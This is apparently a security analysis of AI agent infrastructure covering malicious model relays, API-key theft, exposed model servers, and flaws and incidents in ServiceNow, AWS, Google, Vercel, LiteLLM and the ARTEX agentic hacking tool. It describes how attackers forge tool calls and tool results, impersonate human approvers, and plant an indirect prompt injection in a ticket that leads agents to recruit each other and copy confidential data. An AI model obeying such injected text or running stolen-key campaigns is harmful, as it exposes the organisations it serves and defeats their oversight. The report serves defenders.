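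In the tool test, some requests included a harmless tool and told the model not to use it. Four relays returned a total of 30 calls to that tool in the first round, 24 of them from one relay. The official APIs returned none. No relay repeated the fault in the second round, and the researchers did not carry out any of the calls. The cause could have been a faulty format conversion rather than fraud, but an agent that relied on the relay to enforce its limits might have used a tool that its owner had switched off.

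The billing test compared the number of input tokens that relays and official APIs reported for identical requests. Five relays reported about 4,200 to 60,000 more tokens per request. For one Astra question, the official count was 36 and three relays reported more than 4,400. The relays may have added long instructions of their own or changed the count.

Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six relays, and all six charged exactly their listed prices for the usage they reported. Only one of the six was among the five relays with large surpluses, and its customers paid for the extra tokens, which came from text they had not sent. At its prices, the surplus on the Astra question would cost about $870 per million requests.

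### Whether the two studies agree

Wu and colleagues also checked 3,332 answers to harmless requests about code and software installation for malicious additions, such as a suspicious package or web address, and confirmed none. This result is compatible with the April study's finding of nine malicious routers.

The number of relays tested matters more than the number of answers collected, because a malicious operator controls every answer from its own relay. If 2.1% of relays altered tool calls, as in the earlier sample, even a perfect test of 20 randomly selected relays would have found none that did so about 65% of the time.

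The two studies also sent very different requests. Liu and colleagues ran an agent that carried out commands, and they planted credentials for a thief to find. Wu and colleagues sent separate questions, with no credentials, long conversations or tool use. The router that attacked only autonomous sessions would probably not have attacked requests like these.

The samples also came from different markets. The April routers came mostly from Chinese-language communities and shops. The October relays had English websites, accepted cards or PayPal and required a deposit of no more than $15. The relays' operators may be more honest on average, but neither sample was random and both left out services that sell only to companies.

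The studies agree that a customer cannot judge a router by its price or by a short trial. The April evidence is more worrying for the retailer because those tests resembled an agent at work. The October results also show that a relay can fail its customers without attacking them.

### How much real traffic passes through bad routers

These studies can't show how many real requests malicious routers alter, because the accounts researchers buy for themselves don't reveal how many other customers a router has. The April study found that nine of its routers (2.1%) altered requests, but routers vary enormously in size. Those nine would handle almost none of the traffic if they had only a few dozen customers between them, but might handle a third of it if one were the most popular cheap router in its market.

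Bad routers would alter only some of the requests that pass through them, because an attacker can select its victims. A router that interferes with one session in a thousand might steal more than a router that attacks all its customers and soon loses them. Fu and colleagues report more than 240 million downloads of one packaged form of LiteLLM, which suggests that gateways are very common, although one organisation can download the program many times. Most copies presumably belong to honest owners.

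The 440 sessions at the decoy relays are the best direct evidence that real agents send work through services their users did not choose. They show that this happens, but calculating how often would also require the total number of sessions in the same market. A retailer that buys directly from the provider avoids the problem.

### Attempts to steal model keys

Researchers measure key theft with honeypots, decoy systems that record what attackers do. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoys that offered files full of canary AWS credentials. From 29 August to 3 September 2026, visitors using six machines rented from Google's cloud service took 53 credentials according to the summary, or 52 according to the main text.

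On 29 August, one machine took 17 sets of credentials. Ten seconds later it began trying them on Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to AI models, by requesting one of Amazon's cheapest models. On 3 September, another machine did the same with a single set, also after ten seconds. The post documents such rapid trials for at most 18 of the 53 sets, so it is unclear whether the thieves tried the rest this way.

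The visitors' software looked for the settings files of coding agents and MCP clients, as well as ordinary cloud credentials. It posed as the web crawlers of well-known AI companies, probably so that websites would let it through. The visitors might have been one person or several people using the same program.

Amazon refused every request to a model because hrbrmstr had given the credentials no permissions. This kept the experiment cheap and safe, but it also ended each theft at the first step, before the thieves' aim was clear. They might have wanted free use of a model, a working key to sell or a way into the rest of the owner's account.

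Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers a wider range of decoys, including LiteLLM gateways and programs for building agents. Attackers exploited a flaw that made LiteLLM's MCP gateway accept almost any text as a valid token. Some also searched the running program's memory for its master key, which controls the gateway and is not always stored in a file. They asked the gateway which model it could reach, presumably to judge what the access was worth.

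Attackers who do this know how gateways work. Several others used the decoys to mine cryptocurrency, as they might have done with any hacked server. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* also reports that attackers looked for gateway keys, and that some used exposed model servers to attack third parties.

Wiz and Zenity both sell security products, so they have an interest in showing that the threat is serious. Wiz gives no total number of attacks or attackers, so its report cannot show whether either is increasing. For one kind of attack on agents, Wiz had not captured the original malicious prompt, so it reconstructed the likely wording.

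Decoys are also easier to steal from than most real systems. The hrbrmstr machines returned their credentials to anyone who requested the right file, which a careful company's server would not do. The decoys show that thieves search for model keys and can use them within seconds, but they do not show what proportion of real companies have one stolen.

### How stolen access reaches a buyer

Security companies call the unauthorised use of a model account "LLMjacking". A thief may use the account or sell access to it. The security company Sysdig described three stages of this trade in a campaign called Operation Bizarre Bazaar: automated scanners looked for open model servers and MCP servers, the operators checked which ones worked and how good they were, and a marketplace sold access to customers.

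Techzine, a technology news site, reports that decoys run by the company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions from this campaign between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. One program can produce thousands of sessions, so this total doesn't measure how many criminals were involved. It also doesn't measure how much access they sold.

Stolen access costs the seller very little, so he can undercut the official price and still profit. The buyer may not know where the access comes from. The key that Liu and colleagues leaked was later used for strangers' coding sessions, as one would expect if somebody had resold it, although the people who found it may have used it themselves. A low price alone doesn't prove that access was stolen, since a relay may have a bulk discount or be spending money to attract customers.

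This trade could harm the retailer in two ways. If somebody steals its key, it pays for the thief's requests. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, the 100 million tokens on the leaked key would have cost $200, and the 2 billion at the decoy relays would have cost $4,000. If the retailer buys cheap access that depends on another company's stolen key, its agents stop working when that company cancels the key. Until then, its customers' data passes through a criminal's service.

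*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026), a report by Sysdig's director of threat research, describes attackers who use stolen model access to build hacking agents for further attacks. The provider's logs would link that activity to the account's owner, who might have to explain it.

### Model servers open to the internet

Some organisations avoid providers and routers by running a model on their own machines. Many use Ollama, a free program for running models locally. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the internet, and it does not require a password.

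*Silent Brothers*, which SentinelLABS published in January 2026, gives the most detailed count. Working with Censys, the researchers found 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. The hosts were not all online at the same time, and the researchers saw 36% of them only once. About 23,000 appeared in more than 100 observations, which better indicates how many hosts an attacker could rely on finding.

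Other counts differ widely. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, in the newsletter insecurestack, reports more than 25,000 hosts from a Shodan search in April 2026, compared with 1,139 from a similar search by Cisco Talos in September 2025. It argues that better indexing cannot explain all of this 22-fold rise. The true growth was probably much smaller, because the Cisco Talos search must have missed most hosts. SentinelLABS scans that also covered September 2025 found many more.

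SentinelLABS found that 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which it considers the most serious risk. A host can advertise tool calling if its model can produce tool calls, even if nobody has connected the model to a tool, so strangers may be able to reach files or other programs through far fewer hosts. A stranger who finds an ordinary open server can use its computing power at the owner's expense, but does not automatically gain access to the traffic between the owner's agents and their model, as a router's operator does.

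## Flaws that researchers found in agent products

A vulnerability report describes a fault in a particular product, usually with a working demonstration. It proves that the fault existed in certain versions and that someone in the right position could have exploited it, but not that anyone did. It also doesn't show how common such faults are, because researchers choose their targets and rarely write about products in which they found nothing. Scans of deployed servers measure that better.

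Severity scores are easy to misread for the same reason. The usual score, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage would follow, not how likely an attack is. Two of the flaws described below, in products from ServiceNow and Google, each scored 9.3. In January 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the ServiceNow flaw's technical impact as total but listed no known exploitation, according to GCVE, a public database of flaws. For the Google flaw, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) gives an estimated chance of exploitation below 1%.

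### McHire: a weak password and an unchecked number

In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, the website where people apply for jobs at McDonald's restaurants. Applicants chat with a recruitment agent called Olivia, made by Paradox.ai. The site also had a login for Paradox staff. The researchers tried "123456" as both the username and the password, and gained administrator access to a test restaurant.

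That account should have shown them only the test restaurant's applicants. But the API identified each application by a number, and when the researchers lowered the number, they received a stranger's application. The API checked that the caller had logged in, but not whether the caller was allowed to see that application. An attacker could have collected names, contact details and chat messages.

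The figure of 64 million comes from the researchers' own test application, which was numbered about 64 million, so roughly that many earlier applications appeared to be accessible. The figure counts applications rather than people, and some of the records held no personal information. The researchers opened seven records, five of which contained personal details. Paradox fixed both faults within about a day of the report and said, based on its own logs, that nobody else had used the test account. There is no public evidence against that statement.

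The model behind Olivia did not contribute to the leak. An ordinary application form with the same password and API would have leaked just as much. The case is relevant because a recruitment agent used by thousands of restaurants stores their applicants' conversations in one place, where a single missing check exposes them all.

### ServiceNow: acting as anyone with an email address

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run internal services, such as IT support. Its Virtual Agent is a chatbot that follows fixed workflows, for example to reset a password or file a ticket. The Virtual Agent API lets employees use the chatbot from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow.

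In October 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, found a flaw in this API that he called BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420). AppOmni sells security products for business software, including ServiceNow's.

The API has to establish which outside program is sending a message and which employee the message is from. It can identify the program by a fixed secret and the employee by account linking, which matches a Slack user, for example, to a ServiceNow account. When ServiceNow extended the API to its newer AI agents, it supplied ready-made configurations in which both checks were weak. Every customer received the same secret, so anyone who learned it from one installation could use it at all the others. Account linking required only an email address as proof of identity. An outsider who knew the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore send messages as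 that administrator without a password and without going through the organisation's single sign-on or second login factor.

Costello considers the damage from these two faults alone to be fairly small. The chatbot could do only what its workflows allowed, and its replies went to a preset address that the attacker could not read. The attacker's best option was to send the support staff a request that seemed to come from a colleague. What made the flaw critical was that the same API could also start AI agents:

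1. ServiceNow had built a separate interface for outside agents that use the A2A protocol. It required an account. Behind the login, however, it only converted each request into the chatbot's format and placed it in the chatbot's queue.
2. The Virtual Agent API accepted requests in that format directly. An outsider with the shared secret could therefore go around the login.
3. An internal workflow started whichever agent the request named, provided that the agent was active and the impersonated user had permission to use it. It did not matter whether the customer had ever made that agent available in a chat channel.
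4. ServiceNow had installed the same powerful example agent for every customer. It could create records in any table of the database, including the tables that list users and their roles.

Costello had the agent create a new account and make it an administrator. He then set a password through the normal reset page and logged in with full access.

A human approval step offers little protection if an attacker can impersonate the approver. ServiceNow had set the agent's record-creating tool to supervised mode, in which a person must confirm each action. The agent's request for approval went to the address that Costello could not read, but he could guess when it had been sent. He sent his approval in the administrator's name, and the system accepted it.

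AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later ServiceNow replaced the shared credential and removed the example agent. ServiceNow said in its advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, that it updated most of its hosted installations on 30 October and sent updates to partners and to customers who run the software themselves. The official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), followed on 12 January.

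No one was known to have exploited the flaw when it became public, according to Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026). This makes a large, noisy campaign unlikely, but a quiet one could more easily have gone unnoticed because the attacker's actions would have appeared under a real employee's name.

AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability discovered to date. Nobody can check that ranking, and it benefits AppOmni, which has a product to sell. The company also says that nearly half of its customers in the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, use the two applications involved, but it does not say how many of them ran an affected version.

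Costello's advice on prevention is more useful than the ranking. Requiring a second login factor at the linking step would have stopped the attack before it reached an agent. Requiring single sign-on for ordinary logins would not have been enough, because the attacker could have told the agent to change that setting or create another way in. The retailer in the refund example would face the same risk if it connected its refunds agent to an old chat API whose login was adequate when the chatbot only gave out opening hours.

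### Agents that recruit other agents

In Costello's other ServiceNow case, the attacker had a legitimate account with very few permissions and wrote a support ticket without impersonating anyone.

ServiceNow's agents can find and enlist each other when one cannot finish a task alone. AppOmni explains that this depends on three settings, all on by default. The underlying model must support the feature, and the agents must belong to the same team and be marked as discoverable. ServiceNow automatically marks agents as discoverable when a customer publishes them, and puts agents published to the same chat channel in one team. An administrator may not realise that any of this has happened.

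Costello published two standard agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One read support tickets and sorted them into categories, and the other could read, create and change records. As the low-level user, he then filed a ticket whose description contained an indirect prompt injection. In it, he instructed any agent reading the ticket to copy the text of a second, confidential ticket into it, and to find another agent if it could not do this itself.

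When the administrator asked for the ticket to be categorised, the sorting agent read the description and called the record-changing agent, which copied text from the confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket. This let the attacker read text from a ticket he could not open. In other tests Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and, where the installation could send email, to email data out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

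By default, ServiceNow's agents act with the permissions of the user who started the task, although news coverage can give the impression that a weak agent borrowed a strong agent's permissions. The agents could read the confidential ticket because the administrator had made the request, and they could copy it because the second agent had a tool for doing so. This made them a confused deputy, which required both the administrator's permissions and the second agent's tool. If a low-level employee had asked for the same categorisation, the agents would not have had permission to open the ticket.

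The case also shows how a default setting can cancel the benefit of narrow agents. On its own, the sorting agent could do almost nothing with a malicious instruction, but automatic discovery gave it access to all its teammates' capabilities. In laboratory experiments, models have often complied with requests from other agents, and here the product delivered such requests through a connection that nobody had planned.

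ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quotes him as saying that the discovery was alarming because it was expected behaviour under certain default settings. Customers can change all of those settings. Costello advises them to put agents with powerful tools in separate teams and to run such tools in supervised mode, since the attack works only if the tools act without confirmation.

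That advice is sound for this attack, because a real administrator would see an odd request to copy one ticket into another and could refuse it. But a busy administrator may approve the request without reading it. BodySnatcher defeated supervised mode altogether, which shows that an approval is only as reliable as the login used to give it.

### Tools that ran without the model

A model only names the tool to call, so the software that makes the call must check that the request came from the model. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented CoreBreak, their name for a group of flaws in agent products from AWS, Google and Vercel. In each product, someone could trigger a tool call that the model had not requested.

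The AWS product is a "harness", a managed service that runs agents for customers. Each request to its API contains the conversation so far. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), if the last message contained a tool call, the software could run the tool immediately. This is correct when the model has just written the call, but whoever sent the request could also have written it, and the software did not distinguish between the two cases.

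Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), software for building agents, can pause before a risky action and wait for a person to confirm it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, when the confirmation arrived ADK did not check that the tool belonged to this agent, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the details matched the original call. If the refunds agent asked an employee to approve £40, an attacker who could alter the stored record of the session could have sent back an approval for £400, and ADK would have acted on it.

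Vercel's flaw was in two packages that connect applications to coding agents. The agent works inside a sandbox, and a relay lets it use certain tools outside. The relay was supposed to serve only an approved helper program. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* explains that the relay recognised the helper by looking for a file path in the command that had started the calling program. Any program can include that text in its command, so a malicious software package inside the sandbox could look up secrets or change live systems. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the same mistake in the other package in *CVE-2026-64651* (2026).

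The three flaws differ considerably in what an attacker needs before exploiting them. *CoreBreak*, a detailed blog analysis from trackr.live, criticises news reports for mostly leaving this out. It is also the source for the AWS score and the dates of the Google and Vercel fixes.

| Product | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Fix | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS harness | A valid login to the harness | Any tool set up on that harness | AWS changed its own service by 31 July 2026 | 8.6 |
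| Google ADK | A way to alter the session's history | The agent's tools, without genuine approval | Version 2.5.0, 16 July 2026 | 9.3 |
| Vercel packages | Hostile code already in the sandbox, on Linux, during a session with outside tools | Those outside tools | New versions, 10 July 2026 | 6.3 |

trackr.live found no public record of anyone using these flaws in an attack.

Safeguards inside the model do nothing against such an attack because the model never runs. Training a model to refuse harmful requests, giving it standing instructions, and filtering its inputs and outputs only work when the model reads or writes something.

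Limits outside the model still apply when an attacker triggers a tool directly. An attacker who triggers the retailer's refund tool this way can ignore the agent's standing instruction never to pay out more than £100, but not a £100 limit enforced by the payment system itself. AWS makes a similar point about its own flaw, saying that a harness with few tools exposed only those tools and one with no tools exposed nothing.

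The severity of the AWS flaw depends on who the caller is. The caller needed a valid login and could have asked the agent to use its tools anyway. But if the retailer's website holds the login and passes on whatever the customer's browser sends, a customer could send a ready-made tool call instead of a complaint and issue a refund without the model being able to refuse. The website can prevent this by accepting only plain text from the browser and building the rest of the request itself.

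Vercel's repair added the missing check. The relay now accepts a request only if the model has just produced a call with the same tool name and input. Each authorisation expires quickly and can be used only once.

### One behaviour, fixed in a service and documented in a kit

AWS fixed its managed harness on the server, so customers had nothing to do. The same behaviour remains in the Python version of Strands Agents, its open-source kit for building agents. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* explains that an agent treats its message history as trusted and, if the latest message is a tool call, runs the tool "with no model call in between". Developers who accept history from outsiders must remove such calls first.

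The behaviour has a legitimate purpose, as trackr.live acknowledges, because it lets a paused agent resume where it stopped. A managed service can detect that a request came from outside, but a kit often can't, because history that the application loaded from its own database looks identical to history it copied from a stranger's request. AWS therefore has a reasonable technical reason to treat the two products differently, although this does not help a developer who never reads that page of the documentation.

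Removing tool calls also leaves a security gap. Strands Agents warns that an outsider can insert a forged tool result, which the model will treat as fact. For example, a customer could add a false result saying that the warehouse has received his returned kettle, and the model might then approve the refund itself.

AWS's *Security and access controls* makes AWS responsible for the infrastructure and the basic structure of requests to the harness. The customer is responsible for deciding who may call the agent and for checking what callers send. The documentation states that agents running on AWS's platform without the managed harness have "no server-side protection" against inserted tool calls.

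Some of the behaviours AWS leaves to its customers are at least as dangerous as the one it fixed. A caller who can set the model options in a request may be able to send the agent's signed request, with its session credentials, to an address he chooses. He may also be able to point the agent to instructions and scripts he has written. AWS documents both possibilities and suggests that customers strip these settings from requests by people they do not fully trust. Neither has a CVE number, because both features work as designed. The retailer could therefore install every security update and still be exposed if its website forwarded requests without filtering them.

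### The dispute over starting MCP servers

In April 2026 a similar disagreement arose over MCP. When an MCP server runs on the user's own machine, the agent's application has to start it. It does this by passing a command, normally taken from a settings file, to MCP's official software, which runs it.

The security company OX Security argues that this is a flaw in the official software, because it runs any command passed to it, whether or not the command starts an MCP server. For example, if a form on a company's website lets users enter the command for a new agent tool, anyone who can reach the form can run programs on the company's machine, with access to the same files and keys as the agent. Many products use the official software, so on this view a safeguard there would protect all of them.

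Anthropic says the behaviour is expected because the function exists to start programs, and that developers who build on it must check the input before they pass it on.

OX Security shows that the consequences are serious wherever a stranger's text can reach this function, but not that every product with the official software is vulnerable. A laptop's owner who types the command himself can do nothing that he couldn't do before. The number of products or downloads therefore shows only how many developers could make the mistake. Finding out how many have made it would require examining the products one by one.

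Anthropic's argument shows that the software cannot solve the problem alone, because it cannot distinguish a command written by the machine's owner from one written by an intruder. A filter for suspicious commands would be easy to evade, because many genuine MCP servers start through general-purpose tools that can run almost any code. But the argument does not show that the present default is the best one available. The software could require each application to list in advance the programs it may start, and refuse to start any others unless the developer deliberately removed the limit. Some developers would find this a nuisance, but it would make careless ones safer.

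GCVE's *GHSA-xrxf-jgv3-qmrm* (2026) describes a flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Versions up to 0.23.0 loaded settings from the user's current project folder without asking, and those settings could include commands for starting MCP servers. Anyone who downloaded a malicious project and ran Codex inside it also ran the attacker's commands.

The entry classes this as a critical flaw in Codex, not in MCP, which fits Anthropic's position because Codex trusted a stranger's file. But OpenAI has far more security expertise than most companies that build agents. If its developers could overlook the check, others will too, which is the best practical reason to build a safeguard into the shared software. Anthropic is probably right that the function is not a vulnerability in itself, but OX Security has the stronger case on what should happen next, because relying on thousands of developers to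 remember the same precaution has a poor record in software security.

### Ordinary faults and unsettled responsibility

Most of these flaws would be familiar to an engineer who had never worked with AI, and other recent reports describe similar ones. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4810* (2026) describes versions of Google's ADK that let a stranger run code on the server without logging in. AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) concerns tools that store an agent's memories for several customers. The tools kept customers' memories apart with a single label, which they let the model fill in. An attacker could try to persuade the model to change that label, much as a person changed a number in McHire to see someone else's record.

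Agents mainly increase the damage that flaws can cause. BodySnatcher is the clearest example, because Costello assessed the same two faults with and without an agent behind them. On their own, the faults allowed a misleading message to the support desk, but with an agent they gave an outsider control of the whole installation. The difference came from the permissions that ServiceNow had given an example agent, which many customers may never have used. Removing unused agents would have blocked the route that Costello demonstrated, but not the impersonation.

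Agents also have some flaws that older software did not. A conventional program rarely needs to verify that a language model wrote an instruction, or to prevent text in a ticket from bringing in another program. AWS and Vercel nevertheless fixed their flaws in a conventional way, by making the software check where a request came from before acting on it.

Researchers and vendors find it hardest to agree on what counts as a flaw when a product works as intended. ServiceNow, AWS and Anthropic have each described a risky behaviour as intended or documented and left customers or developers to guard against it. This is partly reasonable, because only the business using the product knows which of its callers are strangers and which of its agents should never work together. It also suits the vendor, which avoids the cost of a redesign and an entry in the CVE catalogue. Customers who look only for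 security updates will not hear about such behaviours.

Responsibility should depend on who made the choice. A customer who switches off a protection or forwards strangers' requests unfiltered, against clear advice, is responsible for the result. If the unsafe arrangement is the default, as when ServiceNow grouped agents into teams automatically, the vendor is better placed to change it, because a new default reaches every new customer, including those who never open the settings page.

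## Attacks and accidents in working systems

Most flaws that researchers have reported in agent products have no known victims. But since August 2025, attackers have stolen data and credentials from many organisations through the software that connects agents to models and business systems. Agents have also caused harm without an attacker. Early accounts of such incidents usually come from the affected company or a security firm, and they often give the number of organisations that an attacker targeted, which can be many times the number it broke into.

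### Salesloft Drift: one supplier's tokens

Drift is a sales chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft. Many of its customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records. Each connection relied on OAuth tokens that Drift stored. In August 2025 thieves used those tokens to copy the customers' records.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of the thefts, which ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves used the connection between Drift and Salesforce by presenting genuine tokens, which Salesforce accepted. Google does not attribute the thefts to a flaw in Salesforce itself. After exporting the records, the thieves searched them for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Google believes these credentials were their main aim. A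 password pasted into a support request could therefore let the thieves into a system that Drift had never connected to.

Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a note to clients from the law firm McDermott. The thieves also took refresh tokens, The Hacker News (2025) reports. Programs use these to get new access tokens without asking the user to log in again, so making access tokens expire after an hour rather than months does little to stop a thief who has a refresh token. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft.

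Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, but its report gives no number of confirmed thefts. Google's first assessment covered only Salesforce. On 28 August it added that the thieves had used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

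The model behind the chat agent played no known part in the theft, so the case is mainly evidence about the risks of connecting systems. Drift was one of many connected services for each customer, but Salesloft held the tokens for all its Drift customers, so one break-in exposed hundreds of organisations. The retailer in the refund example could have secured all its own systems and still lost data this way. It could have reduced the loss by giving Drift a token that let it add sales contacts but not export support requests.

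### LiteLLM: malicious versions of a gateway

On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway on PyPI, the public directory from which developers install Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attack probably began with Trivy, a security scanner that ran in the project's build system. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and the maintainers believe that credentials stolen through it gave them access to LiteLLM's publishing process. The attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI without changing the project's public source code, so reading that code would not have revealed the attack.

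The malicious versions searched the machine for API keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and sent what they found to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

LiteLLM's maintainers say that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, until PyPI blocked them. This is hard to reconcile with other accounts. The AI company FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the attack to PyPI, and the security firm Integrity360 puts FutureSearch's discovery at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload. *Security Townhall Updates*, a later account by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, repeats the 40-minute figure and adds that PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the software between 10:39 and 16:00 to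 check their machines, which allows for the uncertainty.

The discovery was partly luck. According to Integrity360, an error in the malicious code made it start copies of itself until FutureSearch's machine crashed. Without the error, the code might have stayed available for longer.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged image were not affected, because it fixes the exact version of each component. The attack could affect people who had requested the newest version or had installed an agent framework or MCP server that fetched LiteLLM automatically. Some in the second group may not have known that they used LiteLLM.

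The maintainers describe who may be affected but do not say how many machines were infected. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise*, by the security firm NetSPI, reports 95 million downloads in the preceding month. At an even rate, that would be about 88,000 downloads in 40 minutes. The number of infections was probably much lower, since automated systems account for many downloads and downloads of older versions were harmless.

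Attackers who take over a gateway do not always go after its model access. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes a machine running LiteLLM that began mining cryptocurrency on 12 June. The machine had access to the models on Amazon Bedrock, but the intruder apparently wanted only its computing power. The attacker could plausibly have got in through the machine's remote-login port, which was open to the internet, but the security company Darktrace could not prove this. Darktrace found no sign that a published LiteLLM flaw was involved. The customer shut the machine down.

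### A hacking tool made of specialised agents

The attackers in the ARTEX campaigns of autumn 2026 wanted access to AI models. ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. A developer published it on GitHub on 26 July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

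ARTEX divides its work much as the retailer does. According to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, one agent breaks the operator's aim into goals, a planner turns these into short tasks, and worker agents carry them out with ordinary security tools. Another agent writes up the confirmed results. The agents share a record of the systems and weaknesses they have found, and the planner assigns more tasks each time an entry is added.

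The program has no model of its own and calls those of outside providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, through their APIs. Its operator therefore needs API keys, and somebody has to pay for every step. An FBI alert of 13 November, summarised in NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, found that attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models. The alert attributes this to the models' ability, low cost and lack of visible refusals when an operator presents the work as penetration testing.

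The developer withdrew ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, saying that it was meant for authorised tests. By then other users had made more than 12,000 copies of the code, and these remain in circulation.

### Stolen keys that paid for more theft

Amazon runs MadPot, a worldwide network of decoy systems. Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that these decoys captured requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026, and that the requests contained the agents' working notes. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes more fully what Amazon learned from them.

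In the largest campaign, the agents looked for AI applications that were open to the internet, extracted their API keys, tested the keys and added the working ones to a shared pool. They then used the pooled keys to make the model calls needed to find more. The notes listed hundreds of targets, including gateways such as LiteLLM, One API and Veloera, and two programs for building AI applications, Dify and FastGPT. The operators had told the agents to work through countries in a fixed order, prioritise companies' live systems over personal projects, and grade each key by what it could reach.

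The weak point was usually the gateway's login or configuration. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* mentions default administrator passwords, unfinished installations, exposed settings files and published flaws. An attacker can exploit any of these without manipulating a model. The article adds that the attackers preferred gateways that could hold keys for several providers.

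Amazon could read the notes because an agent's requests to a model include its instructions and a record of its earlier steps. Amazon's decoys looked like services that provide access to models, and the ARTEX agents presumably used them to get that access for free. In doing so, they sent Amazon their operators' plans.

Whether such an operation can pay for itself depends on a simple ratio:

return = value of model use from an average stolen key ÷ cost of the model use needed to find one

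Suppose thieves use $5 of model time to find a working key and get $20 of use from it before its owner cancels it. The return is 4, so the pool grows as long as there are enough open gateways to find. If owners capped each key at $4, the return would fall to 0.8, and the thieves would have to add their own money. A spending cap on its key therefore limits the retailer's bill and makes the theft less worthwhile. The real values are unknown, but cheaper models lower the cost of searching, and so do more capable ones if they need fewer attempts.

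Amazon has unusually direct evidence of what the attackers intended but weaker evidence of what they achieved, because the notes come from the attackers' own agents, which may have recorded a success that never happened. Amazon warns that not every target in the notes was necessarily breached, and it notified AWS customers who might be affected so they could investigate. The number of working keys and the cost to their owners remain unknown. Moses gives 3 October and 5 November as the dates of the captured requests. Cybernews treats them as the start and end of the campaign, but the agents may have been active before and after.

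Amazon links the activity, with moderate confidence, to several separate groups connected to China. Amazon bases this on the simplified Chinese in the instructions, Chinese time-zone settings, the choice of targets and the tools. Some instructions also excluded targets in mainland China. Moderate confidence seems about right, because these signs are consistent but an outsider could imitate the language and the time zone fairly easily.

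### Five minutes from search to stolen data

On 5 November Microsoft published a case in which an agent went from its first search to extracting data in five minutes. The security company GitGuardian retells it in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*:

1. The agent searched public code on GitHub and found a client secret, a fixed password with which an application identifies itself.
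2. It signed in to Microsoft's cloud as that application.
3. It asked for the contents of an Azure Key Vault, a service in which organisations store passwords and keys. A batch of requests failed because they used the wrong version of the API.
4. About 28 seconds later, the agent sent requests in the correct version, and these succeeded.

The login worked as designed, but somebody had left a valid secret in public code. The application's permissions then determined how much the agent could read. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that five minutes was the time in one observed case, not an average. Sources disagree about the software. GitGuardian connects the case to ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360 says Microsoft attributed it to agentic tools in general.

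The 28 seconds show the effect of capability better than the five minutes do. The agent changed its requests and continued without help, whereas a fixed script that used the wrong version would have failed until somebody corrected it. The leaked secret was therefore more useful to the attacker than it would have been with a simpler tool.

GitGuardian also tested how readily such an agent finds secrets. Its researchers hid nine credentials in a simulated code project and gave it to a version of ARTEX that had no special tool for finding them. The agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated the project. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the instructions did not mention credentials. One of the eight was a key that a developer had deleted from the current files but that remained in the project's history. The model refused to use the credentials, so the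 test covers only discovery.

Attackers can find many leaked secrets in public code. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new ones on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. More than 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The company sells tools that detect leaked secrets, so it benefits from these figures, but the share of old secrets that still work suggests a simple remedy. If the retailer's key leaks, the retailer should cancel it before cleaning up the code.

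### Attempts and confirmed break-ins

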